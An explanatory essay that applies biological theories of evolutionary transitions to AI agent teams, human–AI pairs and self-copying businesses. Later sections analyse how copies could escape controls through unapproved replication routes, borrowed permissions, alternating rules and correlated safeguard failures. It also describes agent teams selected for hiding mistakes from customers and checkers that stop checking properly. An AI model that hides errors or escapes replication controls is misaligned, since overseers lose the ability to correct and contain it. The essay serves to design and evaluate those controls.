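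Biologists use the term "transition in individuality" for a change in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a larger entity that reproduces as a whole. Examples include genes joining into chromosomes, two microbes merging to form the ancestor of all cells with a nucleus, and single cells giving rise to animals and plants. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, like an animal's cells, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike partners join, as the two microbes did (Rainey, 2023, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*). A team of copies of one model would be a fraternal case, and a person paired with an AI would be an egalitarian one.

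### How cells became parts of a body

A free-living cell reproduces by dividing, but a skin cell's descendants die with the animal. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) describes a completed transition as one in which the parts can replicate only within the whole, which becomes the unit of selection. Competition among the parts can still return, as it does in cancer, when a mutant cell stops responding to the signal to stop dividing and outgrows its neighbours.

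Explaining how a transition begins is harder. Selection among groups can't have first made groups reproduce, because groups can't evolve this way until they reproduce. *Design for an Individual* (2022) therefore requires any explanation to start from selection on the existing parts. Rainey proposes that the environment can supply what the groups lack, a process biologists call ecological scaffolding.

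Rainey's example is a pond where bacteria have used up most of the oxygen. Cells grow best at the surface, but they need a reed to hold on to. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which stays at the surface only because it clings to the reed. When a mat grows too heavy, it collapses and dies, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. Each new mat grows from a single cell, so it resembles the mat that cell came from. The mats therefore vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although the cells have evolved nothing that makes this happen. Cells that divide more slowly but produce more glue form longer-lived mats, which have more chances to seed empty reeds. Eventually the mats may evolve a life cycle of their own and no longer need the reeds.

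A company that copies agent teams keeps the teams separate and starts new ones from those that did well. A team can therefore become a unit of selection before its members have evolved any ability to reproduce together, but it remains one only as long as the company keeps doing both.

### Two fleets of agents

*Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, distinguishes two meanings of selection involving groups. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), biologists count individuals. The group matters because it affects how well its members do, and a fit group is one whose members leave many offspring. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), biologists count groups, and a fit group is one that founds many new groups.

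Suppose two companies each run a fleet of 100 agents. Cooperators spend some time writing notes that help the rest of the fleet. Free-riders use the notes but write none, so they finish more tasks. Each company therefore copies its free-riders 10 percent more often than its cooperators. Fleet A starts with 80 cooperators and fleet B with 20. Good notes make a whole fleet more useful, so fleet A grows to 180 agents and fleet B to only 120.

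If each cooperator in fleet A leaves x copies on average, each free-rider leaves 1.1x, so

80x + 20 × 1.1x = 180

This gives x ≈ 1.76, or about 141 cooperators and 39 free-riders. The same calculation for fleet B gives 22 cooperators and 98 free-riders.

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 80 of 100 | 141 of 180 | 80% to 78% |
| Fleet B | 20 of 100 | 22 of 120 | 20% to 19% |
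| Both fleets | 100 of 200 | 163 of 300 | 50% to 54% |

The cooperators' share falls within each fleet but rises overall, because most cooperators belong to the fleet that grows faster. Applying the Price equation with each fleet as a parent separates the two effects. The difference in growth between fleets raises the cooperators' overall share by 6.0 percentage points, and the free-riders' advantage within fleets lowers it by 1.5.

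This is MLS1, because only the agents multiplied and there are still two fleets. The cooperators' gain is also temporary. In the example, each fleet grows by a percentage equal to its share of cooperators. If that continues, cooperators peak at about 65 percent of all agents after six rounds and fall below half in the fifteenth. By then nearly all the agents are in fleet A, where free-riders are still gaining.

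The gain can last if each new fleet consists of copies of a single agent. Each fleet then contains only cooperators or only free-riders, and the free-riders have nobody's notes to use. Under the same growth rule, a fleet of cooperators doubles every round, while a fleet of free-riders doesn't grow. Free-riding can come back only if somebody alters an agent. If the companies founded each fleet with a large random sample from an old one, every new fleet would inherit the old mixture, and free-riders would continue to gain within it.

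The two ways of counting can also rank the same groups differently. Fleet A might grow to 180 agents and never found another fleet, while fleet B's owner publishes its setup and three other companies start fleets from it. Fleet A is fitter if we count agents (MLS1), and fleet B is fitter if we count new fleets (MLS2). Okasha argues that transitions typically begin with MLS1 and end with MLS2, once the groups themselves reproduce.

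Rainey reports an experiment on bacteria that shows how strong selection on groups can be. The researchers used two strains that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, and put an equal mixture, which looked yellow, into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an equal mixture and started two new ones from each of the rest, using samples of about 100 cells. Choosing by colour kept the mixture going. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the green cells, which divided slightly faster, took over within 35 rounds. But the researchers did all the copying and decided what to select for, so this was the breeder scenario applied to groups.

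### When the whole is fitter than its parts

In the fleet example, a fleet's growth is just the sum of its members' copies. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod argued that during a transition, the group's fitness stops being a simple average of its members' fitness. He studied *Volvox*, a green alga that forms hollow balls of cells. Most cells beat their tails to keep the colony swimming and never reproduce. A few grow into new colonies.

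A simplified version of Michod's model gives each cell a score for reproduction, b, and one for survival, v. A cell living alone needs both, so its fitness is b × v. Cells in a colony can divide the work, so the colony's fitness is their average b multiplied by their average v.

| Colony of two cells | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Fitness of each cell alone | Fitness of the colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | b = 0.4, v = 0.4 | b = 0.4, v = 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
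| Specialists | b = 1, v = 0 | b = 0, v = 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The specialists form the fitter colony, though neither could leave descendants on its own. Specialising helps here because a cell that tries to do both jobs does each poorly. If generalists could score 0.6 on both, their colony would have a fitness of 0.36 and dividing the work would have no advantage.

Agents can depend on one another in a similar way. A checker that only inspects other agents' work is useless alone, so nobody would deploy it by itself, but a team that includes one may be well worth copying. The members' average usefulness on their own would then be a poor guide to how often people copy the team. Unlike a *Volvox* cell that has lost the ability to divide, though, the checker doesn't need its team in order to reproduce, because an engineer can paste its prompt into another team at any time.

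Wilmsen and Kost distinguish how well a living thing's parts work together from whether it can evolve as a unit. A mule's organs work together as well as a horse's, but mules are sterile and leave no descendants. Many agent teams are like mules. A developer assembles one for a project, the members divide the work efficiently, and nobody starts another team from it.

### Three candidates

The origin of multicellular life suggests three tests for whether a group has become an individual. Each new group should pass through a bottleneck, so that a change at that stage affects the whole group. The parts should reproduce only through the whole. Something should also stop the parts from competing in ways that harm the whole.

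| Candidate | Bottleneck | Reproduction only through the whole | Suppression of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Yes, a single cell | Yes, with rare exceptions | Strong, though cancer can break it |
| Agent team copied from one template | Yes, if the company discards what members learn | Only while nobody copies members separately | Yes, if the team's results alone decide what people copy |
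| Model family maintained by a company | For single models, not for the family | No | Partial, since the company decides which models to keep |
| Person with a personal AI | For the person, not for the pair | No | None |

The team template comes closest to being a single unit of selection. Suppose a company stores the instructions for a planner, three workers and a checker in one file and starts every new team from it. The file then acts as a bottleneck, as a single agent's prompt can. Workers can't become more common relative to planners, because each team has one planner and three workers no matter how they perform. Bad habits that members pick up from one another also tend to disappear when the team ends. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread quickly among teammates but hardly reached agents that started afresh.

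The team stays together only because the company copies it whole. If engineers start reusing the checker in other teams, it has its own lineage again. Selection could then favour a checker that suits many teams moderately well over one that suits its original team perfectly.

Competition inside a group doesn't always harm it. In the *Economy of Minds* experiments, agents competed for money and their groups still got better at the tasks, because agents earned money by doing good work. Competition becomes a problem when a member can gain copies by doing something that harms the group, as the free-riders in the two fleets did.

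A model family is more like a population than an individual. It lasts and changes as its company adds and retires models, but it doesn't produce a second family. Its models have descendants individually. For example, developers made the eighteen direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face without copying the rest of IBM's models. Families do compete for customers, and the more popular ones end up with more running copies, which is a form of MLS1, like the growth of fleet A.

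A person and their personal AI currently fail all three tests. People have children without passing on their AI, and the provider copies the AI to strangers whether or not its users have children. The interests of the person and the AI can therefore diverge. For example, a provider may profit from an AI that takes up its users' evenings, even if those users have fewer children as a result.

### Could a person and an AI become one individual?

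Rainey argued in 2023 that changing this would be easy. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and require parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Each child would then inherit both a parent's genes and an AI shaped by that parent's life. These pairs of person and AI would vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection could act on them. The AI device wouldn't need to reproduce by itself, because the law would serve the same function as the reeds in the pond. Some of this already happens informally when parents hand down phones with their apps and data still on them.

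Rainey thinks a similar transition among people alone is practically impossible. Human societies compete and replace one another, but they don't produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives. A government could in principle divide people into groups, forbid migration and split the successful groups, but individuals would have strong reasons to break the rules, so someone outside the groups would have to enforce them forever.

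Unlike older tools such as hammers, which also affect their users' lives and have improved over generations, a personal AI can learn from each user and change what the user does next. Rainey expects this ability to make the user and the AI increasingly dependent on each other. Rainey also worries that a state, or a political or religious group, could alter what children inherit to serve its own ends.

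Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but selection on the pairs would be very slow. If people with one type of inherited AI had 10 percent more children than everyone else, they would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. Faithful inheritance would also be difficult. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, and if every model lasted that long, a family would change models about 14 times per generation. Saved memories and preferences might survive the changes, but much of the AI's behaviour would come from the current model. Companies' updates would change these pairs much faster than differences in the number of children could.

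*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers an AI that doesn't reproduce. It is spread across the world's institutions, advises people, learns from them and modifies its own code. Rainey and Hochberg compare what might follow to the merger of two microbes that produced cells with a nucleus. That partnership probably began loosely, and may even have been hostile, before the microbes became inseparable. They suggest that AI could end up coordinating memory and decisions, as the nucleus coordinates the cell, while people provide energy, bodies and reproduction.

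Their evidence that this has begun is mostly about influence and dependence. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists their examples: AI systems already affect whom people meet and what jobs and education they can get, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and make decisions. None of this amounts to reproduction. People depend on electricity grids for nearly everything, but children don't inherit grids from their parents in a way that makes families with better grids a separate lineage.

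Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to the article, that minds and machines can become more closely integrated without forming a new unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a single system of memory and thought with it. A navigation app, for example, can become indispensable and still be an external aid. Shi does not consider the highest level established anywhere yet, and even a person and an AI that reached it would not necessarily reproduce as a unit.

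### Three routes and a contagious cancer

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that an AI which persists without reproducing is not enough. An autogenic transition is one in which a lineage produces something new from within itself and then comes to inherit it as part of a larger individual. The article describes three routes to a human–AI individual:

| Route | What the AI does | What is still missing |
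|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Lasts, learns and changes the conditions in which people live and reproduce | Reproduction of people and AI together |
| Replicating AI | Forms its own evolving lineages, which then enter partnerships with people | AI lineages of this kind, and a way to keep the partners' interests aligned |
| Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children as part of their upbringing | A stable rule of inheritance |

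Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for a single unit of selection. Persistent AI could come close if institutions allowed people to have children only together with a particular AI system, though only the people would reproduce. Replicating AI would face the same problem as partnerships between species, in which each partner may do better by exploiting the other. Such partnerships last when the partners can punish cheating or choose other partners.

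Something that a lineage produces can also escape from it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer. One dog tumour began as the cells of a single animal and now spreads from dog to dog as living cells. Similar cancers have arisen in Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Their cells mutate and undergo selection over many generations, so they are Darwinian populations. But they remain parasites and have not formed a new individual with their hosts.

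The dog cancer is an escape rather than a transition because it succeeds by spreading to new dogs, whether or not its current host has puppies. An AI that spread from customer to customer would be in much the same position, even if every customer liked it. To form a new individual with people, it would have to leave more copies mainly by helping its own users leave more descendants.

An exploitative lineage doesn't always stay harmful to the group it came from. Rainey describes experiments in which mutant bacteria that exploited their group later founded new groups, much as eggs give rise to new animals. In the fleet example, free-riders could found new fleets only if they could give rise to cooperators again, since a fleet of only free-riders has no agents to write the notes.

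### Businesses that copy themselves

Businesses may be better candidates than families, because they could reproduce much faster. They vary and compete, but most don't have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if software contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. The owners could copy the software to a new city, and it could recruit and train staff there. Franchises already do something similar with operating manuals, though they still rely on experienced managers.

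Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops this idea from theory, without experiments, and its conclusions are preliminary. Most organisations rarely replicate because training people and transferring an organisational structure take a lot of resources. AI agents would reduce the resources needed for both, and businesses that didn't earn enough couldn't replicate. Schönfeldt expects competition among such businesses to reward closer cooperation and a stricter division of labour, which would make people and agents more dependent on the organisation.

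These businesses would probably qualify for MLS2 before they qualified as individuals. A successful one could found many others, and its software would provide a bottleneck. But its employees could resign, its agents could work elsewhere and its owners could sell the parts. The employees would also have children independently of the business, so the human lineage would remain separate, and the business would pass on jobs for people to fill rather than the people themselves.

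### A different major transition

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn of a major transition, but in theirs AI becomes a separate and stronger lineage, whereas in Rainey's scenarios people become parts of a new individual. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Szathmáry fears evolving AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". One lineage can replace another without the two merging into a new individual, as when grey squirrels replaced red squirrels in much of Britain.

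Both uses of the term come from the theory of major transitions that Szathmáry developed with John Maynard Smith in 1995. The theory covers changes in how living things store and transmit information, as well as groups becoming individuals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) gives the example of the change from RNA to DNA as the carrier of genetic information. Evolving AI could be a major transition in that sense without any group of agents becoming an individual. The article also notes that agent teams blur what counts as a single AI, but that increases in scale and complexity also occur in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

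The two dangers require different evidence. Displacement requires AI lineages that reproduce outside human control and compete with people for resources, which Müller and colleagues think is near and Boudry thinks is far off. It doesn't require agents to cooperate. Absorption into a larger individual could happen even if people still made every copy, as long as they copied the combination as a whole and rarely copied its parts separately.

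People could also lose control within a combined individual. Of the two microbes that merged, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in an "essential but subordinate role", even though they created the AI. Hochberg is less worried, pointing out that past transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the whole cell, but it is little reassurance if people might be in the position of the mitochondria.

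### Safer agents or better-coordinated ones

Selection on whole teams favours cooperation within a team when cooperation gets the team copied. This doesn't necessarily make the agents safer for anyone outside the team. Honeybee colonies are among the most cooperative groups in nature, and their workers will die stinging an intruder to defend the colony.

The arithmetic for the two fleets depends little on what "cooperation" means. Suppose the cooperators spend their time hiding their teammates' mistakes from customers instead of writing notes. The agents that don't do this finish more of their own work, so their company copies them 10 percent more often. But customers see fewer faults in the fleet where more agents hide mistakes, and that fleet grows faster. With the same numbers as before, the share of agents that conceal mistakes rises from 50 to 54 percent. Selection between groups can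 therefore spread concealment even when the agents that practise it are copied less often than their teammates.

A team's internal checks can also weaken. Suppose the workers make an error in 5 percent of tasks and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors. Customers then receive a wrong answer in 0.5 percent of tasks. Now suppose the checker comes to share the workers' assumptions, perhaps because teams that argue less finish sooner. If it then misses all of one half of the errors and still misses a tenth of the other half, customers receive a wrong answer in 2.75 percent of tasks, more than five times as many. If customers rarely notice, the faster team will still leave more copies.

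The same pressure can act on people inside an organisation. Rainey expects businesses built around copied AI systems to hire, train and keep people who comply with the systems' routines. An employee who stops the work to question an agent's decision slows the business. If the harm from bad decisions falls on outsiders, a business that loses such employees may grow faster than one that keeps them. Every team member and employee could then be cooperating smoothly even when the organisation most needs somebody to object.

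Selection on groups could also favour safety if whoever copies the teams measures it. In the bacterial experiment, green cells had the advantage in every well, but choosing whole communities by colour stopped them taking over. A company could likewise copy the teams whose work caused the least harm, even if careless agents were more productive within each team. The researchers could see each community's colour directly, whereas a company would have to find the harm before selecting against it, including any harm that the team's members had cooperated to hide.

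## Interventions that limit copying, variation and inheritance

A company can't select against harm it hasn't found, but it can still slow or stop evolution by limiting copying, variation or inheritance. Evolution by selection requires all three, so preventing any one of them stops it, whatever customers prefer.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues propose that people control replication and treat variants of a model as genetic material. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists their proposals in more detail. A person would have to approve each deployment and any step an agent takes to host itself. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and submit them for review. The list also includes licensing, staged releases, audits, and ways for people to override a system.

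The most demanding of these proposals is absolute central control of reproduction, because, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any weaker control will "select most strongly for traits that enable escape".

### Controls on copying

Approving every new instance by hand would take about 21 full-time employees at a company that starts 10,000 instances a day, if each approval took one minute. The company would more likely approve a version once and set a maximum number of instances. *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggested a similar approach for robots that evolve. They could reproduce only in one or a few centres, where people could limit the number built each day, test new robots before release and halt reproduction altogether. This would be easier with robots than with agents, because building a robot takes parts and machinery, while copying an agent takes only its files and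 a computer to run them.

An approval rule fails if agents can multiply in a way it doesn't cover. According to *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), an agent can copy its files, branch off from an existing system, start another instance, move to another host, create a successor or pass on its working notes. An agent could also use another's permissions, for example by asking an agent that is allowed to start new instances to do so. The Brighter Side of News describes a precedent in Tierra, a digital ecosystem more than 30 years old in which self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby programs.

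Companies that rent out computers could refuse any agent that has no accountable person behind it, or cap what an agent may spend on new servers. Both measures would lower the reproduction number of self-funding agents by making copies slower or more expensive. They would also inconvenience legitimate customers whose software rents extra servers at busy times. And they wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into servers or finds a company that doesn't check.

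Two rules that would each end a population of agents can let it grow if they alternate. Suppose each agent runs for one week. In odd weeks, agents on a company's own servers may each start two successors on rented servers, and agents on rented servers may start none. In even weeks, the permissions are reversed. Either rule alone would end the population within two weeks, because any successors would be on servers where they couldn't reproduce. But if the company alternates the rules, 100 agents on its own servers become 200 after one week and 400 after two. Cadotte gives an example of this kind, and another in which two lineages that would die out separately grow together because each raises the other's rate of reproduction. Testing one rule or one lineage at a time would miss both problems.

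Developers can also sign each approved version. They use a secret key to compute a code from the agent's files, and a hosting company checks the code before running them. The check fails if anyone has altered the files. To revoke a version, the developer adds it to a list that hosts must refuse. Signing requires little extra computing, but the developer has to protect the key and hosts have to do the checks. Revocation also lets the developer switch off agents that customers rely on.

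A valid signature shows that the signed files haven't changed, but the agent may still be unsafe. If the signature covers the weights and prompt but not the memory, an approved agent can learn harmful behavior from its memory and still pass. A host that never receives the latest revocation list will keep running a revoked agent. Permits that expire every day would solve this second problem, because an agent would stop unless the developer renewed its permit. But a failure in the renewal service would stop every customer's agent.

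### How many copies escape

Suppose each copy has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing its revocation control, perhaps because somebody installs it on a host that doesn't check signatures. Among a million copies, ten lose the control on average, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. Now add a second control with the same failure rate, such as a spending limit. If the two fail independently, the expected number of copies that lose both is

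1,000,000 × (1/100,000)² = 1/10,000

But a person who moves an agent to an unregistered server may disable both controls at once. The next table shows how much this matters.

| Copies losing the first control that lose the second for the same reason | Expected escapes among a million copies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 |
| All | 10 |

Even if only 1 percent of the failures share a cause, escapes are about a thousand times as common as they would be if all failures were independent.

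Failures can also be linked across copies. TechRadar raises the possibility that if one AI found a way to escape, every other AI could learn it immediately. In a population of a million copies, an average of ten escapes could then mean a 1-in-100,000 chance that all of them escape together, which is a very different risk from ten copies escaping separately.

Inheritance makes the second control less effective over time. A copy that has lost one control passes on that loss, so its descendants need to lose only the other. Suppose a million new copies replace the previous million in each round, every copy leaves one successor on average, and nobody checks for missing controls. After 100 rounds, about 2,000 copies have only one control left, and about one copy is likely to have lost both, even though the failures are independent. If the company checked every copy in each round and removed any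 with a missing control, the expected number of copies losing both over the 100 rounds would be 0.01.

Selection can raise the failure rate too. Suppose ten of every eleven copies belong to a variant in which one copy in a million loses its revocation control, and the rest belong to a variant in which one in 10,000 does. The average is 1 in 100,000, as before. If customers prefer the second variant and it grows to half the population, the expected number of escapes rises from 10 to about 50, although neither variant has changed. Cadotte therefore argues that a safety guarantee should cover every mix of variants that selection could produce.

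Defenders can remove escaped copies, but others may keep escaping. If ten copies escape in each round, and each escaped copy leaves 0.8 copies on average in the next, every escaped lineage eventually dies out, but new escapes keep the number at large at around 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. Cadotte shows that if the authorised population keeps growing and its copies keep producing escapes at the same rate per copy, the escaped population eventually grows just as fast.

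These calculations partly support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's demand for absolute control. If escaped copies can reproduce faster than people remove them, one escape may be enough to start a feral population. Otherwise, imperfect control can keep their numbers low, although each escaped copy is another chance for a self-sustaining variant to appear. A company could therefore accept some escapes by a weak agent that would be unacceptable from one that can earn money and find its own servers.

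### Escape rates for engineered microbes

Biologists face a similar problem with genetically modified microbes, and they have measured how often their safeguards fail. One safeguard is a kill switch, a genetic circuit that kills the cell when it leaves set conditions. Another makes the microbe depend on a nutrient that people must supply, and the expiring permit would work similarly. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to guarantee that no cells escape. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends that no more than 1 cell in 100 million escape.

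| Safeguard | Reported escape rate | Most survivors expected among 100 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Deadman and Passcode kill switches | Below 1 in 10⁷ | 10,000 |
| NIH recommended limit | 1 in 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Kill switch in gut bacteria that responds to a chemical and to temperature | Below 1 in 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Two-input kill switch in yeast | Below 1 in 10⁹ | 100 |
| Acidity-sensitive kill switch | Below 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 |
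| Several safeguards combined in *E. coli* | Below 1.3 in 10¹² | 0.13 |

The yeast figure comes from *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* (2026), and *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design* (2026) collects the other switches' rates. Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015) developed the combined safeguards in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*.

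The acceptable failure rate for a safeguard depends on how many copies people plan to run. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* (2013) calculates that a dense two-litre culture of *E. coli* contains a hundred billion cells, so a safeguard that just meets the NIH limit of one survivor per 100 million cells could leave a thousand survivors. At the same limit, a million agents would yield 0.01 escapes on average, but the 1-in-100,000 rate assumed for agents is a thousand times worse. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* (2026) considers that if a single gene controls the switch, escape is almost certain in the much larger populations that biologists would release in fields.

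Kill switches in engineered microbes are difficult to maintain because a cell that loses its switch survives when the others die. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (2022) describes countermeasures, such as redundant parts and a closely related strain that competes with escaped cells. Some safeguards also make microbes grow more slowly, which gives mutants without them an advantage even before anyone triggers the switch. A control that makes an AI agent slow or annoying has the same weakness, since customers will prefer versions without it.

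*Reprogramming secretion systems* also cautions against multiplying together safeguards' escape rates measured in different organisms and tests. Companies should be equally wary of multiplying the failure rate of a signature check in one agent by that of a spending limit in another. The comparison with microbes is limited because mutations mostly disable genetic switches by accident, one cell at a time, whereas computers rarely make copying errors and people can remove a software control on purpose. The microbial figures are useful for deciding how strict a standard to set, but they don't show whether AI controls can meet it.

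### Controls on inheritance

Agents can multiply without evolving if nothing they acquire reaches a later version. Cadotte therefore advises developers to check separately how many copies a lineage can make and what those copies can pass on. For example, a company that allows only ten instances of an agent but saves all their memories would give its agents more scope to evolve than a company that lets an agent start a thousand helpers but discards everything they learn.

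The strictest measure is to build every new agent from a base of weights and instructions that reviewers have approved. As the Price equation showed for refund agents, selection on a trait has no lasting effect if every copy comes from a base that lacks it. The company also loses useful changes, unless engineers add them to the base by hand. Rebuilding less often takes less work and may be enough. In the earlier model of testing, if the company returned to the original mixture every 12 rounds, the share of concealed unsafe agents would never exceed about 1.5 percent. If the base has a fault, though, rebuilding copies it into every agent.

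Clearing an agent's memory is a cheaper measure that any company running agents can apply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "misevolution" for agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts from accumulated memories or create unsafe tools and reuse them. Reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection. Deleting the memories should work better, but the company has to delete the tools as well. Losing its memories would also make the agent forget its customers' preferences. To avoid this, a company could keep each customer's records for use with that customer and exclude them from the material it uses to build new versions.

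Keeping what deployed agents learn out of their successors' training data is harder, because companies learn from real conversations and customers benefit when a new version handles a common complaint better. Filtering the data for bad behaviour isn't enough, since student models in Dang and colleagues' experiments acquired a destructive habit from records that never mentioned deletion. A company would have to exclude data based on which agent produced it, so it would need to know where all of its data came from. That may be possible for its own records, but a lot of text on the internet is unlabelled AI output. The company would also have to watch for traits that pass through the models it uses to score answers.

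A company that trains its agents on earlier agents' output can add data from other sources, which Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares to immigration. When each generation of models learns from the last one's output, it can lose information by chance, as a small population loses rare genes. Adding verified real data counteracts this loss, and the effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the training set. A developer who doubles the amount of machine-written text therefore wouldn't have to double the real data. This result covers only chance losses, so the same number of examples might not remove a habit that customers or training keep rewarding.

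### Controls on variation

A company can lock an agent's prompt and weights so that neither the agent nor its users can change them. This would rule out agents that rewrite their own instructions, as those in Continual Harness do. It would also slow down repairs, such as the small change to Fin's prompt that removed its false promises.

Locking doesn't stop selection among variants that already exist, such as the concealed agents in the model of testing. To prevent this, the company would have to lock every agent to the same version. All its agents would then have the same weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one would work on all.

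Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's proposal to review adapters and merges allows some variation but requires a person to review each new variant before it is first copied. Developers or websites such as Hugging Face could do this. The work adds up quickly because reviewers can't judge a merged model from its parents alone. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language-model specialists outperformed all of their parents. A hundred approved adapters can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody could test all of these in advance, so reviewers would have to test each combination that somebody wanted to use.

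How models are combined also matters. Having several parents helped when the method kept each parent's strongest contribution, but not when a new model was trained on the average of its parents' outputs. Reviewers might therefore look more closely at merges that keep these contributions. Gilestro also found that lineages can lose the ability to merge if they have learned conflicting conventions. In principle, a developer could use this to stop outsiders merging its models with others, but outsiders with the weights could still fine-tune the models or train a new one on their output.

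### Weights that people have already downloaded

Developers can't recall open weights. Each download is a complete working copy, and its owner can run it offline, alter it and share it. Deleting the original from a website doesn't affect these copies, and owners can remove any check built into the software. If 10,000 people downloaded a model and 99 percent of them deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain.

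Open models are also too widely used to treat as an exception. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that open models accounted for about a third of token use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

People can still limit what agents based on these models can do. The larger models need expensive hardware, so companies that rent it out can refuse unregistered agents. Banks and online services can ask for a signature before they let an agent open an account. Websites that distribute models can require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the models it was made from. These measures make it harder for an agent to spread, but they matter less as models that run on a personal computer improve.

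Developers have the most control before they release the weights. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own servers, so it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It publishes the weights only after a period of use and testing. This delays researchers and small companies that want to study or adapt the model. The period of use and testing can't show what the model will do after others fine-tune it, unless the developer tries some of those modifications first.

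### Auditing an agent for evolvability

Rana and Singh propose an assessment that could help decide which agents need these controls. It covers five properties and is intended to show whether an agent and the system around it contain a working evolutionary loop. They don't apply it to a particular product. The table shows how it applies to Fin, based on what Intercom and its partners have made public.

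| Property | What to look for | Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | The agent starts new instances itself | Not apparent, since Intercom chooses which version to deploy |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over | Present, since each experiment starts from the last winning version |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification | Present, mainly through engineers' changes |
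| Selection pressures | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion | Present and strong, through A/B tests with customers |
| Environmental access | Browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or institutions' workflows | Partial, since Fin works in its clients' customer service |

An auditor with access to Intercom's systems would check the first and last rows most carefully, because public descriptions don't make clear what Fin has permission to do. On this evidence, Fin is part of a working evolutionary loop in which people decide which version to copy. If Intercom let a model rewrite Fin's prompt, run the A/B tests and deploy the winner automatically, the loop could run without people. Only the first row of the table would change much.

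Simply counting the properties would be misleading. Fin has three of them and part of a fourth. A program that breaks into servers and installs exact copies of itself might have only two, replication and access, but it would be a far more urgent problem. Rana and Singh avoid this by linking the release of high-impact agents to fixed thresholds:

- The agent can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
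- Developers sign each variant and can revoke it.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach.
- An independent system logs its high-risk tool calls.
- It passes shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions unlike those it was trained for.

Fin would meet the first threshold if Intercom confirmed that it can do neither. The log would be more useful in practice. For example, if Fin can issue refunds for a client, an independent log would reveal a version that issues too many, even if customers are happy with it.

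Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and the reward models that score answers in training. If engineers discovered that one sentence in a prompt caused false promises, they could use these records to find every later version that inherited the sentence and every other agent that received a copy, instead of fixing only the current version. Records of memories would be the most sensitive because they may include customers' private conversations. Most models on Hugging Face lack recorded ancestry, which shows that voluntary record-keeping is unreliable.

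### What current rules cover

In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must legally assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. It lists self-replication among the capabilities that could create such a risk, and again under loss of control, a risk that providers who sign the Code must always assess. The entry on loss of control also covers models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. Providers have to decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they have set out in advance, but the Code doesn't ban self-replication or the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems.

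Companies can follow the Code or comply in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information and recalling models. A recall wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded.

Laboratories' frameworks treat self-replication as an ability of a single model. OpenAI and Anthropic now give it less weight, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory still treats it as one of five main risks, and in February 2026 Liu and colleagues added a test in which models face persistent threats of termination. Their work on misevolution comes closer to covering inheritance because it examines what agents do with memories and tools they have accumulated. But testing how one agent changes over time doesn't show which of its traits reach other agents.

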